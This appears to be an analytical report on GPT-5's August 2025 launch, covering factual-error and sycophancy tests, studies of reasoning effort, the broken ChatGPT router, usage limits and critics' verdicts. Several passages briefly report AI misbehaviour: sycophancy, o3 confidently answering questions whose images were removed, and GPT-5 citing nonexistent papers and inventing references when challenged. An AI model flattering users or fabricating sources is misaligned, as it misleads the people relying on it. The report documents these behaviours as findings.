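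Access to the web doesn't fully explain why errors fell so much in one test and so little in another. OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking on requests for biographies and for detailed explanations of people, places and concepts, using o3 to list every factual claim in the responses and check it online. With web search on or off, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. One possible explanation is that a model can leave uncertain claims out of a long, open answer, whereas each SimpleQA question requires one particular fact. The model could then make fewer false statements in long answers even if its factual knowledge were no better.

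The smaller reasoning models show a similar effect on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, so it almost never declined to answer. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left about half unanswered. It would rank below o4-mini on a benchmark that counted only correct answers, even though it was much less likely to mislead the user.

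Some of the largest changes were in behaviour that OpenAI had trained for directly. The company scored responses for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, and used those scores as a reward in training. On its test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free accounts and 75% less common for paid ones. OpenAI also rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting when it could not do a task. When testers removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. Someone comparing GPT-5 with o3 would therefore have seen a big advance in honesty about such failures but almost none in memory for facts.

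The fast model did slightly worse than GPT-4o in three of four categories of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules), though OpenAI considered the two nearly equal. It was also worse at giving a developer's or OpenAI's instructions priority over a user's, which OpenAI promised to fix.

### Tasks that take many steps

The comparisons between old and new models change many things at once, but later academic studies varied only the amount of reasoning. The sharpest contrast comes from Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson's *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026). They wanted to know which simple tasks a language model can do when it has to answer immediately, so they ran the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on the same prompts with reasoning disabled and then at medium effort.

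One of the tasks is parity, in which the model receives a string of zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones is odd or even. The string 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 has five ones, so the answer is "odd". A person can solve this by starting at "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. This method works for a string of any length, but longer strings take more steps. A model that must answer at once does a limited amount of computation before it starts writing, while a reasoning model can write down intermediate results and continue from them.

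Altabaa and colleagues used 27 versions of such tasks. They included looking up items in a list, following links in a network, matching brackets and adding binary numbers. The inputs ranged from 8 to 128 items, with 128 examples at each size. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers adjusted most scores with the formula

adjusted accuracy = (a − b) / (1 − b)

where a is the share of correct answers and b is the share that the best constant answer would get. On a yes-or-no task with b = 0.5, a model that is right 95% of the time has an adjusted accuracy of 0.9, the threshold for solving the task.

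Without reasoning, GPT-5 and four other models could reliably solve only the simplest tasks at the largest size, such as checking whether every bit is 1 or whether a particular link appears in a list. At medium effort, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size, but it still failed at bracket matching, binary addition and one lookup task that involved checking three positions. The researchers think the answer format probably caused the bracket failures, because the model had to list every legal next symbol at every point in the string, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong.

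The binary addition results also depend on how the researchers scored unfinished answers. With reasoning on, GPT-5 sometimes ran out of tokens before it finished. This cut off between 3% and 25% of its answers, depending on how the researchers presented the numbers, and they counted these as wrong. Most of the cut-off answers were for medium-length sums, so GPT-5 sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones. Excluding them would have raised accuracy at some lengths by as much as 58 percentage points, although no task would have changed from failed to solved. A tight token limit can therefore make a model look weaker because it reasons for longer.

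The study disabled reasoning with a setting called "none", which was not among the four levels that OpenAI offered at launch. Its prompts also required only the answer, in a fixed format, so the model could not write out intermediate steps. These choices make the contrast between the two settings about as large as it can be. The inputs are also artificial, since people rarely ask ChatGPT for things like the parity of 128 bits.

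*Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) used more familiar problems, from the South Korean university entrance exam that about half a million students take each year. The researchers transcribed all 46 mathematics questions within two hours of their release on 13 November 2025. GPT-5 had come out three months earlier, so the questions could not have been in its training data. The AIME 2025 problems, by contrast, had been public for months before GPT-5's release.

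GPT-5's score rose from 82.6 at minimal reasoning effort to 100 at high, while its token use rose four- to fivefold. The scores are described as exam points converted to a scale of 100, but 82.6 matches no whole number of points out of 152. It does match 38 correct answers out of 46, so GPT-5 probably missed eight questions at minimal effort and none at high.

GPT-5 seems far more capable when it gets 38 of 46 entrance-exam questions right at the lowest setting than when it can't keep track of odd and even. The prompts probably explain some of the difference. Pyeon and colleagues told the model to show its work step by step, so even at minimal effort it could reason in the visible answer. This may also help explain why high effort used only four or five times as many tokens on the exam, compared with 23 times on the Artificial Analysis tests.

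### Where more effort did little or made things worse

On the Korean exam, most of the benefit again came before the highest setting. GPT-5 scored only two or three points lower at medium effort than at high, a difference of about one question. Changing the language of the instructions or the format of the questions affected the score as much. In the main part of the study, which used no special settings, scores ranged from 95.7 to 100 depending on whether the instructions were in Korean or English and whether the questions were given as text or images. One exam of 46 questions is too small to establish that high effort is better than medium. Using the separate verbosity setting to get a longer visible explanation made almost no difference to the score.

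Pyeon and colleagues conclude that minimal or default reasoning is usually the most practical choice, because their efficiency measures divide the score by time and cost. That conclusion depends on how much a wrong answer matters. In the main test, GPT-5 answered all 46 questions for less than $1.80, and even five times that would be under $9. A student who wants correct solutions would pay this to avoid eight mistakes, but a company that processes millions of questions might not.

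Extra effort had a weaker and less regular effect on a task that calls for judgment. Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*, asked models to estimate how thoroughly a set of software tests covered a list of requirements, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three senior engineers had already scored the same 100 sets of tests with the same marking guide. Each model went through all of them five times. The table gives the average distance from the engineers' scores, in points, and the cost of 1,000 evaluations:

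| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7 points, $23.57 | 6.6 points, $46.62 | 6.2 points, $78.96 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.3 points, $3.81 | 8.5 points, $5.81 | 7.2 points, $15.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.7 points, $0.74 | 14.4 points, $2.11 | 17.0 points, $4.66 |

The full GPT-5 model improved with each increase in reasoning effort, by a point and a half in total, while its cost more than tripled. GPT-5 mini did worse at medium effort than at low, and about as well at high effort as at low. GPT-5 nano got worse with each increase, and at high effort it cost six times as much as at low and was much further from the engineers' scores. OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models also did worse with more reasoning. Small models that reason for longer may find more supposed gaps in the tests, including ones that the engineers did not consider important, but the error figures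 alone can't confirm this.

GPT-4o mini, a small, fast model from 2024, had the best result. It was off by 6.1 points on average and cost $1.01 per 1,000 evaluations. Its lead over GPT-5 at high effort is smaller than the variation between GPT-5's own runs, so it is fairer to call the two equally accurate, though GPT-5 cost 78 times as much.

This is a narrow test, and GPT-4o mini may have had an advantage that has little to do with understanding software. Its score matched the engineers' exactly in about a third of cases, compared with 5% for GPT-5 at high effort. Exact matches would be rare on a scale of 0 to 100 unless the engineers and the model often used the same few numbers. A model whose usual scores happened to be close to the engineers' would do well on this measure even if it analyzed the tests poorly. Still, a company that needed scores like its own engineers' would have gained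 nothing here by paying for GPT-5 at high effort.

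## The router failure, the usage limits and the repairs of August 2025

The thinking model could help ChatGPT users only if their messages reached it, and the router that was supposed to send them there broke on launch day. OpenAI fixed the router, then spent a week raising usage limits and restoring some of the choices it had just removed.

### Launch day and Altman's explanation

GPT-5 reached ChatGPT accounts gradually on 7 August 2025. Altman said in a post that day, quoted by BGR, that 20% of paid users had it. BGR's writer, a Plus subscriber, could open GPT-5 on a phone but not yet on the web. As each Free or Plus account switched over, the older models disappeared from its menu. Pro subscribers could bring them back through a setting, but Plus subscribers who disliked GPT-5's answers could no longer switch to o3 or GPT-4o.

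People quickly complained, and VentureBeat collected some of the failures they posted. In one, GPT-5 gave the wrong answer when asked whether 8.888 repeating equals 9. In another, it failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, for which the correct answer is 0.79.

Altman responded on Friday, 8 August, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. He wrote that the autoswitcher, his name for the router, had broken the day before and was "out of commission for a chunk of the day", and that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". He gave the same account in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, he called the fault a "sev", engineers' slang for a serious incident.

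Altman did not say how many hours the fault lasted, what caused it, how many messages it affected or which model answered them. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* took his posts to mean that some queries had not reached the reasoning model. This reading fits Altman's phrase "way dumber" and implies that the fast model answered those queries, but it doesn't show that every message went to the fast model.

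OpenAI does not appear to have published an incident report on the fault. Its *ChatGPT release notes* have six entries between 7 and 15 August, covering changes as small as the accent colour of the chat window. The 7 August entry presents automatic switching between models as a feature of GPT-5, but none of the six mentions that it failed. In April 2025, by contrast, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable, the notes linked to two posts explaining what had gone wrong.

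The monitoring site IsDown copied two status notices. *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5* (2025) records a problem on 7 August that lasted about six hours, and *Users encountering rate limit or model not found errors in GPT 5* (2025) records another on 8 August that lasted about two hours. The length of the router fault remains unknown because neither notice mentions the router. The first notice concerns requests that produced errors, whereas the fault Altman described produced worse answers, though the two problems may have had a common cause.

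### A failure that still produces answers

When ChatGPT's router stopped sending messages to the thinking model, the failure was hard to notice because the conversation continued without an error message. The fast model wrote fluent replies under the name GPT-5, just as the thinking model would have. The main visible difference was the missing pause for reasoning, and someone using GPT-5 for the first time had no reason to expect a pause.

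As with the badly trained router in the Self-Route study, the failure mainly hurt people who asked hard questions, including those deliberately testing the new model.

Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* (2025) reported that Plus subscribers could get around the limit on GPT-5 Thinking by telling ChatGPT to think longer. This relied on the router recognising the instruction, so it probably did little while the router was down. Selecting GPT-5 Thinking from the menu should still have worked, because it bypassed the router.

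The fault also makes the launch-day screenshots hard to interpret. A wrong answer to 5.9 = x + 5.11 could have come from the fast model, either because the router was broken or because a working router classified the problem as easy. It could also have come from GPT-5 mini, if the user had reached a usage limit, or from the thinking model making a mistake. The fault is a good reason to distrust general conclusions from tests run on 7 August, but a particular error can't be attributed to it unless someone knows which model made the error.

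### The fault and the decision boundary

In his post of 8 August, Altman also announced the adjustment to the decision boundary, which determines how a working router chooses between models. The adjustment was a separate matter from the fault.

In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 messages need reasoning. If the router fails and the fast model answers everything, all 200 go without it. A working router set to the medium threshold reduces that number to 50. Lowering the threshold reduces it to 10 but makes many more people wait for reasoning they don't need. Repairing the fault doesn't cause these extra waits.

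Altman didn't say which way OpenAI moved the boundary. Since users were complaining about poor answers, OpenAI probably sent more messages to the thinking model. Both changes came at about the same time, so a user who repeated a failed question on 9 August and got a better answer couldn't tell which change had helped. Altman had written that GPT-5 would "seem smarter starting today", but he announced no change to the models themselves.

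Many users suspected OpenAI's motives. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported a suspicion that the company was using the router to steer costly requests to cheaper models. According to Fortune (2025), some people thought OpenAI might be deliberately misleading them. In a post dated 8 August, which Neowin reproduced, a user complained that the router chose only a small model. A broken router would have looked the same to users, so this user may have been right about the answers but wrong about their cause.

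OpenAI had a motive to limit reasoning, because reasoning is expensive, and nobody outside the company can rule out that cost affected where it set the router's boundary between the faster model and the thinking model. But OpenAI also exempted automatic switches to the thinking model from the weekly limit, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to discourage reasoning. The use of reasoning models also rose after the launch.

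### The usage limits, before and after

The usage limits angered paying users more than the router failure did, and lasted longer. BGR took the launch figures from an OpenAI support document. The later figures for Plus come from PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI’s GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users* and OpenAI's release notes. The only source for the change to free accounts is Sultanli (2025), *OpenAI Increases Query Limits for “Thinking” GPT-5 Model*, which gives no number.

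| Account | At launch, 7 August | After the changes of 9 to 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Free, default GPT-5 | 10 messages every 5 hours, then GPT-5 mini | no reported change |
| Free, GPT-5 Thinking | 1 message a day | GPT-5 Thinking mini, with a higher limit |
| Plus, default GPT-5 | 80 messages every 3 hours, then GPT-5 mini | 160 messages every 3 hours, then GPT-5 mini |
| Plus, GPT-5 Thinking | 200 messages a week, then unavailable | 3,000 messages a week, then GPT-5 Thinking mini |
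| Pro, both | unlimited, apart from rules against abuse | no reported change |

The sources disagree on two of the launch limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) put the Plus limit for default GPT-5 at 100 messages. BGR and Neowin gave 80, which fits better with a doubled limit of 160. For the Team plan, which small companies use, BGR listed unlimited use of GPT-5 Thinking, while Neowin listed 200 messages a week.

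Neowin also reported that Plus subscribers had previously had unlimited use of o3 and o4-mini. That was wrong, according to the limits in TechRadar's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT Plus a massive boost*. Before GPT-5, a Plus subscriber could send 100 messages a week to o3, 300 a day to o4-mini and 100 a day to o4-mini-high, a total of 2,900 a week to reasoning models. At GPT-5's launch, subscribers could choose the thinking model only 200 times a week, a cut of 93%.

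OpenAI could answer that 200 messages a week was twice the old allowance for o3, the model GPT-5 Thinking replaced, and that the router would provide more reasoning without using up the allowance. The second point depended on the router working. While it was down, Plus subscribers could get reasoning only through their 200 weekly messages, and free users through one message a day.

The new limit of 3,000 is just above the old total of 2,900. This fits Altman's promise on 10 August that limits for every class of model would soon be "higher than they were before gpt-5". However, The Decoder found a note on OpenAI's website in which the company called the increase temporary and said it would return to the previous limit "in the near future".

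OpenAI said that GPT-5 might take a few days to reach all free users, and Beebom's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Makes It Free for All ChatGPT Users* reported that the full reasoning capability would reach free accounts slowly. Some of these users may therefore have first used GPT-5 as a fast model with little or no reasoning, even when the router was working. A free user who tested it with a dozen questions in one sitting was also due to get the last two answers from GPT-5 mini.

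The switch to smaller models may not have worked as planned from the start. The OpenAI system card says a mini version of each model takes over when a user reaches the usage limit. But according to the support document that BGR used, Plus subscribers lost access to GPT-5 Thinking after 200 messages, with no smaller replacement. On 9 August, The Decoder reported that the mini versions of both models would start taking over automatically the following week.

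### The repairs, day by day

OpenAI announced most of the changes in Altman's posts and put them into effect over the next few days:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Altman says GPT-5 will seem smarter from that day and that OpenAI is adjusting the decision boundary. He promises Plus subscribers double the limits and the return of GPT-4o, and says ChatGPT will show which model answered. |
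| 9 August | GPT-5 has reached all Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts. Plus and Team limits are double for the weekend, and GPT-4o is available again through a setting. |
| 10 August | Altman announces much higher reasoning limits for Plus and says again that a display of the active model is coming. |
| 12 August | Users can choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. The release notes confirm 3,000 Thinking messages a week for Plus, and GPT-4o returns to the main menu for all paid accounts. |
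| 15 August | OpenAI makes GPT-5's default personality warmer. |

OpenAI began showing which model was active at about the same time as it introduced the three modes. According to The Decoder, users could hover over the "Regenerate" button under a reply to see which model had written it. This solved much of the problem with the launch-day screenshots, because anyone who posted a wrong answer could now say which model had produced it. However, most people would never think to look there, and the label appeared only after the answer.

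Users could also choose among three modes. Auto, still the default, used the router. Thinking sent every message to the thinking model, an option paid users had had since launch. Fast, the new option, sent every message to the fast model. Users could now ask the same question in Fast and then in Thinking to see how much difference reasoning made.

Restoring GPT-4o did not help people who wanted more reasoning, because it is a fast model. A setting called "Show additional models" was more useful to them, since it let paid users bring back o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4.5 remained available only to Pro subscribers because it needed too many GPUs, the chips that run the models. On 15 August, OpenAI changed only GPT-5's tone, saying users had found the model "too reserved and professional". It added small touches such as "Good question" and reported no increase in sycophancy on its own tests.

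By 12 August, ChatGPT's menu had three modes for GPT-5, along with GPT-4o and an optional list of older models. Five days earlier, ChatGPT had offered a single automatic system. The Decoder saw the change as a move away from automatic routing, but the router still chose for people who did not use the menu.

Computing capacity limited what OpenAI could offer. On 9 August Altman warned of a severe shortage in the following week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds new ChatGPT third-party tool connectors to Dropbox, MS Teams* reported that he then set out the company's priorities, the first of which was to give paying ChatGPT users more total usage than they had before GPT-5.

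### How many people used reasoning

Altman justified the higher limits with figures that OpenAI had not published before. In a 10 August post quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that the share of free users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%.

Willison saw the lower figures as a sign of how few people had ever used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o to something better. The Plus figure is more surprising, because these subscribers were paying for access to o3 and o4-mini, yet about 93% of them used neither on a given day before GPT-5. After the launch, about 93% of free users and about 76% of Plus subscribers still used no reasoning model on a given day.

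Altman's figures count people, so they don't show what share of messages reasoning models answered. Suppose 1,000 Plus subscribers each send 10 messages in a day, and 240 of them (24%) use a reasoning model. The reasoning model answers 2.4% of the 10,000 messages if each of the 240 uses it once, and 24% if they use it for every message.

The daily figures also don't measure how many people had tried reasoning over a longer period. If 7% of a fixed group of free users use a reasoning model each day, the share who have used one after a week could range from 7%, if they are the same people every day, to 49%, if they are different people each day. Even at 49%, about half the group would have spent a week with GPT-5 without using a reasoning model.

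Altman published the numbers three days after the launch and did not say which day they described. The rollout had just finished, many people were trying GPT-5 out of curiosity, and the router had been broken for part of the first day. He also did not separate people the router had sent to the thinking model from those who had chosen it themselves. The size of the increase suggests that GPT-5 introduced many people to reasoning models, and Altman expected the use of these models to "greatly increase over time". But while people were forming their first opinions of GPT-5, most users on any given day saw only what it could do without reasoning.

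## What users and critics concluded about AI progress, and how those conclusions held up

Reviewers published their first verdicts on GPT-5 within hours of its release, and many didn't say which mode they had used. In *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions and complained that he often couldn't tell whether a person was reacting to the thinking model, the router or the whole product. Sorting the verdicts by the model behind them clears up some, but not all, of the disagreement.

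### Default ChatGPT, Thinking and the API

Business professor Ethan Mollick tested GPT-5's default setting for *GPT-5: It Just Does Stuff*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He repeatedly asked it to draw an otter using a laptop on a plane as an SVG, a picture written as code, so the model had to place every shape without seeing the result. About two times in three, GPT-5 treated the request as easy and answered at once. The rest of the time, it reasoned for six or seven seconds and produced a much better picture. Adding "think hard" made reasoning more likely but didn't guarantee it, although OpenAI had told paid users that such a phrase would.

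Mollick had early access and wrote his post before OpenAI published its scores, so the router fault of 7 August can't explain these results. OpenAI may have changed the router's decision boundary between his tests and the launch, but the version he used was apparently working.

He still called GPT-5 a big deal, mostly because of the thinking model. He asked GPT-5 Thinking for ten startup ideas and told it to pick the best one and do whatever was needed to make the idea succeed. It also drafted web pages and simple financial plans, which he thought would have taken a team of business graduates a couple of hours. He had much less trust in the weaker GPT-5 models. Shortly after the launch, he warned that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst.

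Several people in Mowshowitz's collection who tried GPT-5 with and without thinking thought only the thinking model improved on its predecessors. One rated GPT-5 without thinking at or slightly below GPT-4o, but GPT-5 Thinking above o3. Taelin, a programmer, thought the fast model was about as bad as GPT-4o, while the thinking model solved debugging problems that no earlier AI he had tried could solve. Mowshowitz considered GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro substantial upgrades over o3 and o3 Pro, but noticed little difference between the default GPT-5 model and GPT-4o in ordinary use. When he took an online test that compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5, he chose GPT-5 11 times and GPT-4o 9 times, which could easily happen by chance.

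In Mowshowitz's follow-up, *GPT-5s Are Alive: Synthesis*, a user says that Anthropic's Claude Opus is smarter than GPT-5 when neither model reasons. Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, replied that this seemed right, but guessed that GPT-5 was better when both models reasoned.

Not everyone who chose Thinking or Pro saw a big improvement. Nabeel Qureshi, a Pro subscriber, found GPT-5 Thinking sometimes better than o3 and sometimes worse, though he called GPT-5 Pro the smartest model on the market. He thought ordinary users moving from GPT-4o would gain the most, but he rarely used those models himself.

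The mathematician Daniel Litt saw at most a very slight gain in mathematics from either Thinking or Pro. GPT-5 Pro got one of his questions wrong and cited a paper that does not exist. His questions were just beyond what o3 could solve, so a model that came closer without reaching the answer would still have failed. Litt thought GPT-5 was much better at searching the web, and it found a reference he had wanted for days.

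People who judged GPT-5 through the API used the thinking model at a known or adjustable effort level, without the router. Willison, who had mainly explored the full GPT-5 model during his preview, made it his new favourite. He didn't find it a dramatic leap over other language models, but he found that it rarely made mistakes, and he never felt the need to retry a question on another model. Programmers using GPT-5 in Cursor, a code editor that calls models through their APIs, disagreed mainly about speed. One switched almost entirely to GPT-5 because it built apps faster and followed his instructions more closely. Another went back to Cursor's automatic model selection, which he said gave him 80% of the quality in a quarter of the time.

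Another programmer compared GPT-5 in the API to a lottery because it sometimes answered like a genius and sometimes barely understood his code. The API doesn't use the router, so the router did not cause all of GPT-5's uneven answers.

Some reviews can't be matched to a particular GPT-5 mode. In Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen found GPT-5 much better than o3 on his topics, which that day included Irish coinage disputes of 1724 and kinds of Buddhism. He also called it "lightning fast", even on complex questions, which could describe either the fast model or the thinking model reasoning briefly. He doesn't name a mode. o3 did better than the fast model on OpenAI's own test of factual recall, so if Cowen used the fast model, he may have preferred it for its speed and writing, both of which he praised.

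### A one-in-three chance of reasoning

Mollick's otter shows how easily people could reach different conclusions from the same product. Suppose that a prompt has a one-in-three chance of getting reasoning, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of getting no reasoning in three attempts is

(2/3)³ = 8/27 ≈ 30%

Out of 27 people who each try the prompt three times, about 8 never see the thinking model's answer and only one sees it every time. If two people try the prompt once each, there is a 44% chance that only one of them gets the thinking model's answer.

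Repeated attempts by the same person might not be independent. The router could, for example, have treated that person's messages alike because of earlier conversations. In the extreme case, it would treat every message from a given person the same way, and two-thirds of people would never see reasoning however often they tried.

The Artificial Analysis scores give a rough idea of how much this mattered. GPT-5 scored 67 at medium effort, close to o3, and 44 at minimal effort, close to GPT-4.1. If a share r of messages gets reasoning, the average is

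44 + 23 × r

For r = 1/3 this comes to about 52. Someone who had always used o3 would lose about 15 points, and someone who had always used a fast model would gain about 8. Other shares give these results:

| Messages that get reasoning | Average score | Change for a former o3 user | Change for a former fast-model user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | −21 | +2 |
| 33% | 52 | −15 | +8 |
| 75% | 61 | −6 | +17 |
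| 100% | 67 | 0 | +23 |

The example depends on some large assumptions. The one-in-three rate comes from a single prompt, and the rate differed for other prompts. The two scores come from API settings, used as a proxy for ChatGPT's models. The formula also assumes that messages get reasoning at random. A good router would choose the messages that benefit most, so its users would do better than the formula implies.

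The average of 52 also doesn't describe what people saw, because no single answer was of that quality. A former o3 user got some answers as good as before and others that were much worse, and would probably remember the bad ones.

The last row shows that former o3 users would have gained almost nothing on these tests even if every message had received medium-effort reasoning.

### How the critics argued that progress had stalled

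Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, made the best-known version of the claim that AI progress had stalled in his essay *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025). He later wrote in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* that the essay had more than 163,000 views.

Many people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances, but Marcus thought GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. GPT-5 scored lower than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Marcus also argued that GPT-5 made the same kinds of mistakes as earlier models, such as losing track of the rules of chess and getting the parts of objects wrong in generated pictures. Some people objected that ChatGPT used an older model to make images, but Marcus rejected this as an excuse because OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 as handling every medium.

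He attributed both problems to language models generalising poorly beyond the kind of data they trained on. He relied on a new Arizona State University study, which described step-by-step reasoning as "a brittle mirage" outside the training data. The study came out the same week as GPT-5, so it is evidence about language models in general and doesn't measure what GPT-5 added.

Marcus accepted that GPT-5 might be a moderate quantitative advance, and said that AI had made real progress in some respects while remaining stuck in others. He concluded more broadly that making models larger would not lead to AGI. But GPT-5 was a poor test of that idea because, by Epoch AI's estimate, it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

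He had used GPT-5 for about an hour. It answered several of his first questions correctly and failed badly only when he turned to images. He doesn't say which mode he used, but his main argument doesn't depend on the mode, because it rests on benchmarks and on what people had expected from the name. Some of his supporting examples are weaker, including errors that users posted within hours of the launch, many of which the fast model may have produced.

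Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, gave more weight to how companies train their models. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, summarised an article he had just written for *The New Yorker*. He argued as follows:

- GPT-3 and GPT-4 were big advances because OpenAI had pretrained larger models on more text.
- After GPT-4, companies continued to scale up pretraining but got less for it.
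- From late 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines a model that already exists.
- Post-training raised scores on particular kinds of task but did not produce the broad gains of earlier years.

Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it. On this view, o1 and its successors were tuned versions of existing models, and the industry could not expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He asked whether current AI might be about as good as it would get "for a while".

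The argument depends mostly on its last step, which has the least support in Newport's summary. He quotes Marcus, who said he did not hear many companies say that 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models, but this is one critic's impression. Newport also doesn't discuss the router or name a mode. Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered* reports that on the program he judged GPT-5 against the transformative technology that people "had been promised ever since GPT-4".

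Other critics treated the router itself as evidence of a stall. Aiden Chaoyang He, the co-founder of TensorOpera, wrote that even OpenAI lacked the ability to train a "super-large model" and had to use a router instead, according to Fortune. But OpenAI had trained a very large model, GPT-4.5, only months earlier. *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI could have made another giant model but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would want it. The company therefore tried to make GPT-5 cheap to run. Altman had an interest in saying so, but his explanation fits the chip shortage that had also slowed the release of GPT-4.5.

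The claim that AI progress had stalled soon reached people who had little experience with any GPT-5 model. Dave Kasten, who advises people in Washington on AI policy, said that many who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". It quoted Altman as saying that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better", though he added that AI models were still improving rapidly. Mowshowitz took the first remark to mean that chatbots had little room left to improve at casual conversation.

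### What the prediction market was asking

Marcus also pointed to Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events and the prices show the odds. He wrote that OpenAI's chance of having the best AI model at the end of August fell there from 75% to 14% within an hour. The market's question was much narrower than its title, so the drop is weaker evidence of what bettors thought of GPT-5 than it appears.

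Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the market's rules. The winner would be the company whose model had the highest score on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at noon, New York time, on 31 August 2025. Chatbot Arena shows people two answers from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. The site can adjust its scores for features that sway voters, such as length and formatting, but the market used the scores without this "style control".

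That setting decided the order. According to CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a policy research centre at Georgetown, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort took first place on the leaderboard in every category. Without style control, however, users noticed that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 1,471 points to 1,462. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of d points gives an expected share of wins of

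1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A nine-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 51%. Voters hardly distinguished the two models, but the market paid out in full on whichever ranked first, so a tiny lead could move the odds a long way. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* records that the bet on OpenAI lost and Google won.

The fall in the odds shows that traders had expected GPT-5 to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly on human preferences. It is weak evidence about AI progress in general, because Google could win at any pace of progress. It also has little to do with the router, because the model that CSET describes at the top of the leaderboard was GPT-5 at high effort.

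### Why people were disappointed

Mowshowitz thought that people had often judged GPT-5 when they should have judged GPT-5 Thinking. If the router was the main cause of the disappointment, people who chose Thinking by hand should have been much happier than everyone else. The other likely causes lead to different expectations about that group:

| Possible cause | What people who chose Thinking should have reported |
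|---|---|
| The router sent messages to the fast model | a clear improvement over o3 |
| Expectations were too high | disappointment, even with a better model than o3 |
| GPT-4o's manner was gone | complaints about tone from former GPT-4o users, few from former o3 users |
| OpenAI's launch charts had errors | distrust of OpenAI's claims, but no worse results in their own tests |
| The gain was modest even at high effort | a slight improvement over o3 that varied between tasks |

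The router explanation fits the people who found the fast model poor and the thinking model excellent, including Taelin. It doesn't fit Litt or Qureshi, or a specialist with a doctorate who read Newport's blog and had been using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 at work. When another reader recommended GPT-5 Thinking, the specialist tried it on a problem from work and thought the answer might be better than GPT-4.1's but was still mostly confident nonsense. When the specialist challenged it, the model apologised and supplied invented references.

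These are anecdotes, and people who post about a new model are not typical users. Opinion was split roughly evenly among Mowshowitz's followers, whom he considered fairly sophisticated. But some people who chose Thinking still struggled to tell it from o3, which suggests that choosing it did not solve the whole problem.

Much of the anger at GPT-5 was about losing GPT-4o, which does little to explain the claim that AI progress had stalled. Thousands of users signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back, and one person who followed OpenAI's question-and-answer session on Reddit described it as mostly people begging for the model's return because of its personality. Many had used GPT-4o as a companion, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would expect this reaction if OpenAI had made progress in reducing sycophancy,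 in which case some users disliked GPT-5 because of an improvement.

Users also had practical complaints. Some found GPT-5's answers too short, and others thought GPT-4o was better for creative work. But paying users could get GPT-4o back from 9 August, before Newport's article came out. He mentions the petition, but his argument doesn't depend on anyone missing the old model.

The faulty charts can explain only a small part of the disappointment. In *GPT-5 hot take*, written at launch, Marcus noted that at least two of OpenAI's graphs had bars that didn't match their numbers. He also mocked a misleading graph about deception. Such mistakes gave people a reason to distrust a company promising expert-level answers, but they could not make GPT-5 worse at answering users' own questions.

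High expectations, unlike problems with using GPT-5, explain why people were disappointed before they had tried it. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a mostly disappointed mood on X before the post's author had access to the model. Some people there were already predicting that advanced AI would take longer to arrive. OpenAI had encouraged high expectations. Before the launch, Altman posted a picture from a *Star Wars* film showing the Death Star, and at the launch he compared GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject.

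The AI newsletter Interconnects argued in *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* that the model was "set up to fail" on some of the hopes for it. OpenAI's fundraising depended on the prospect of AGI, while ChatGPT needed a model cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people, and no model available in 2025 could have met both needs.

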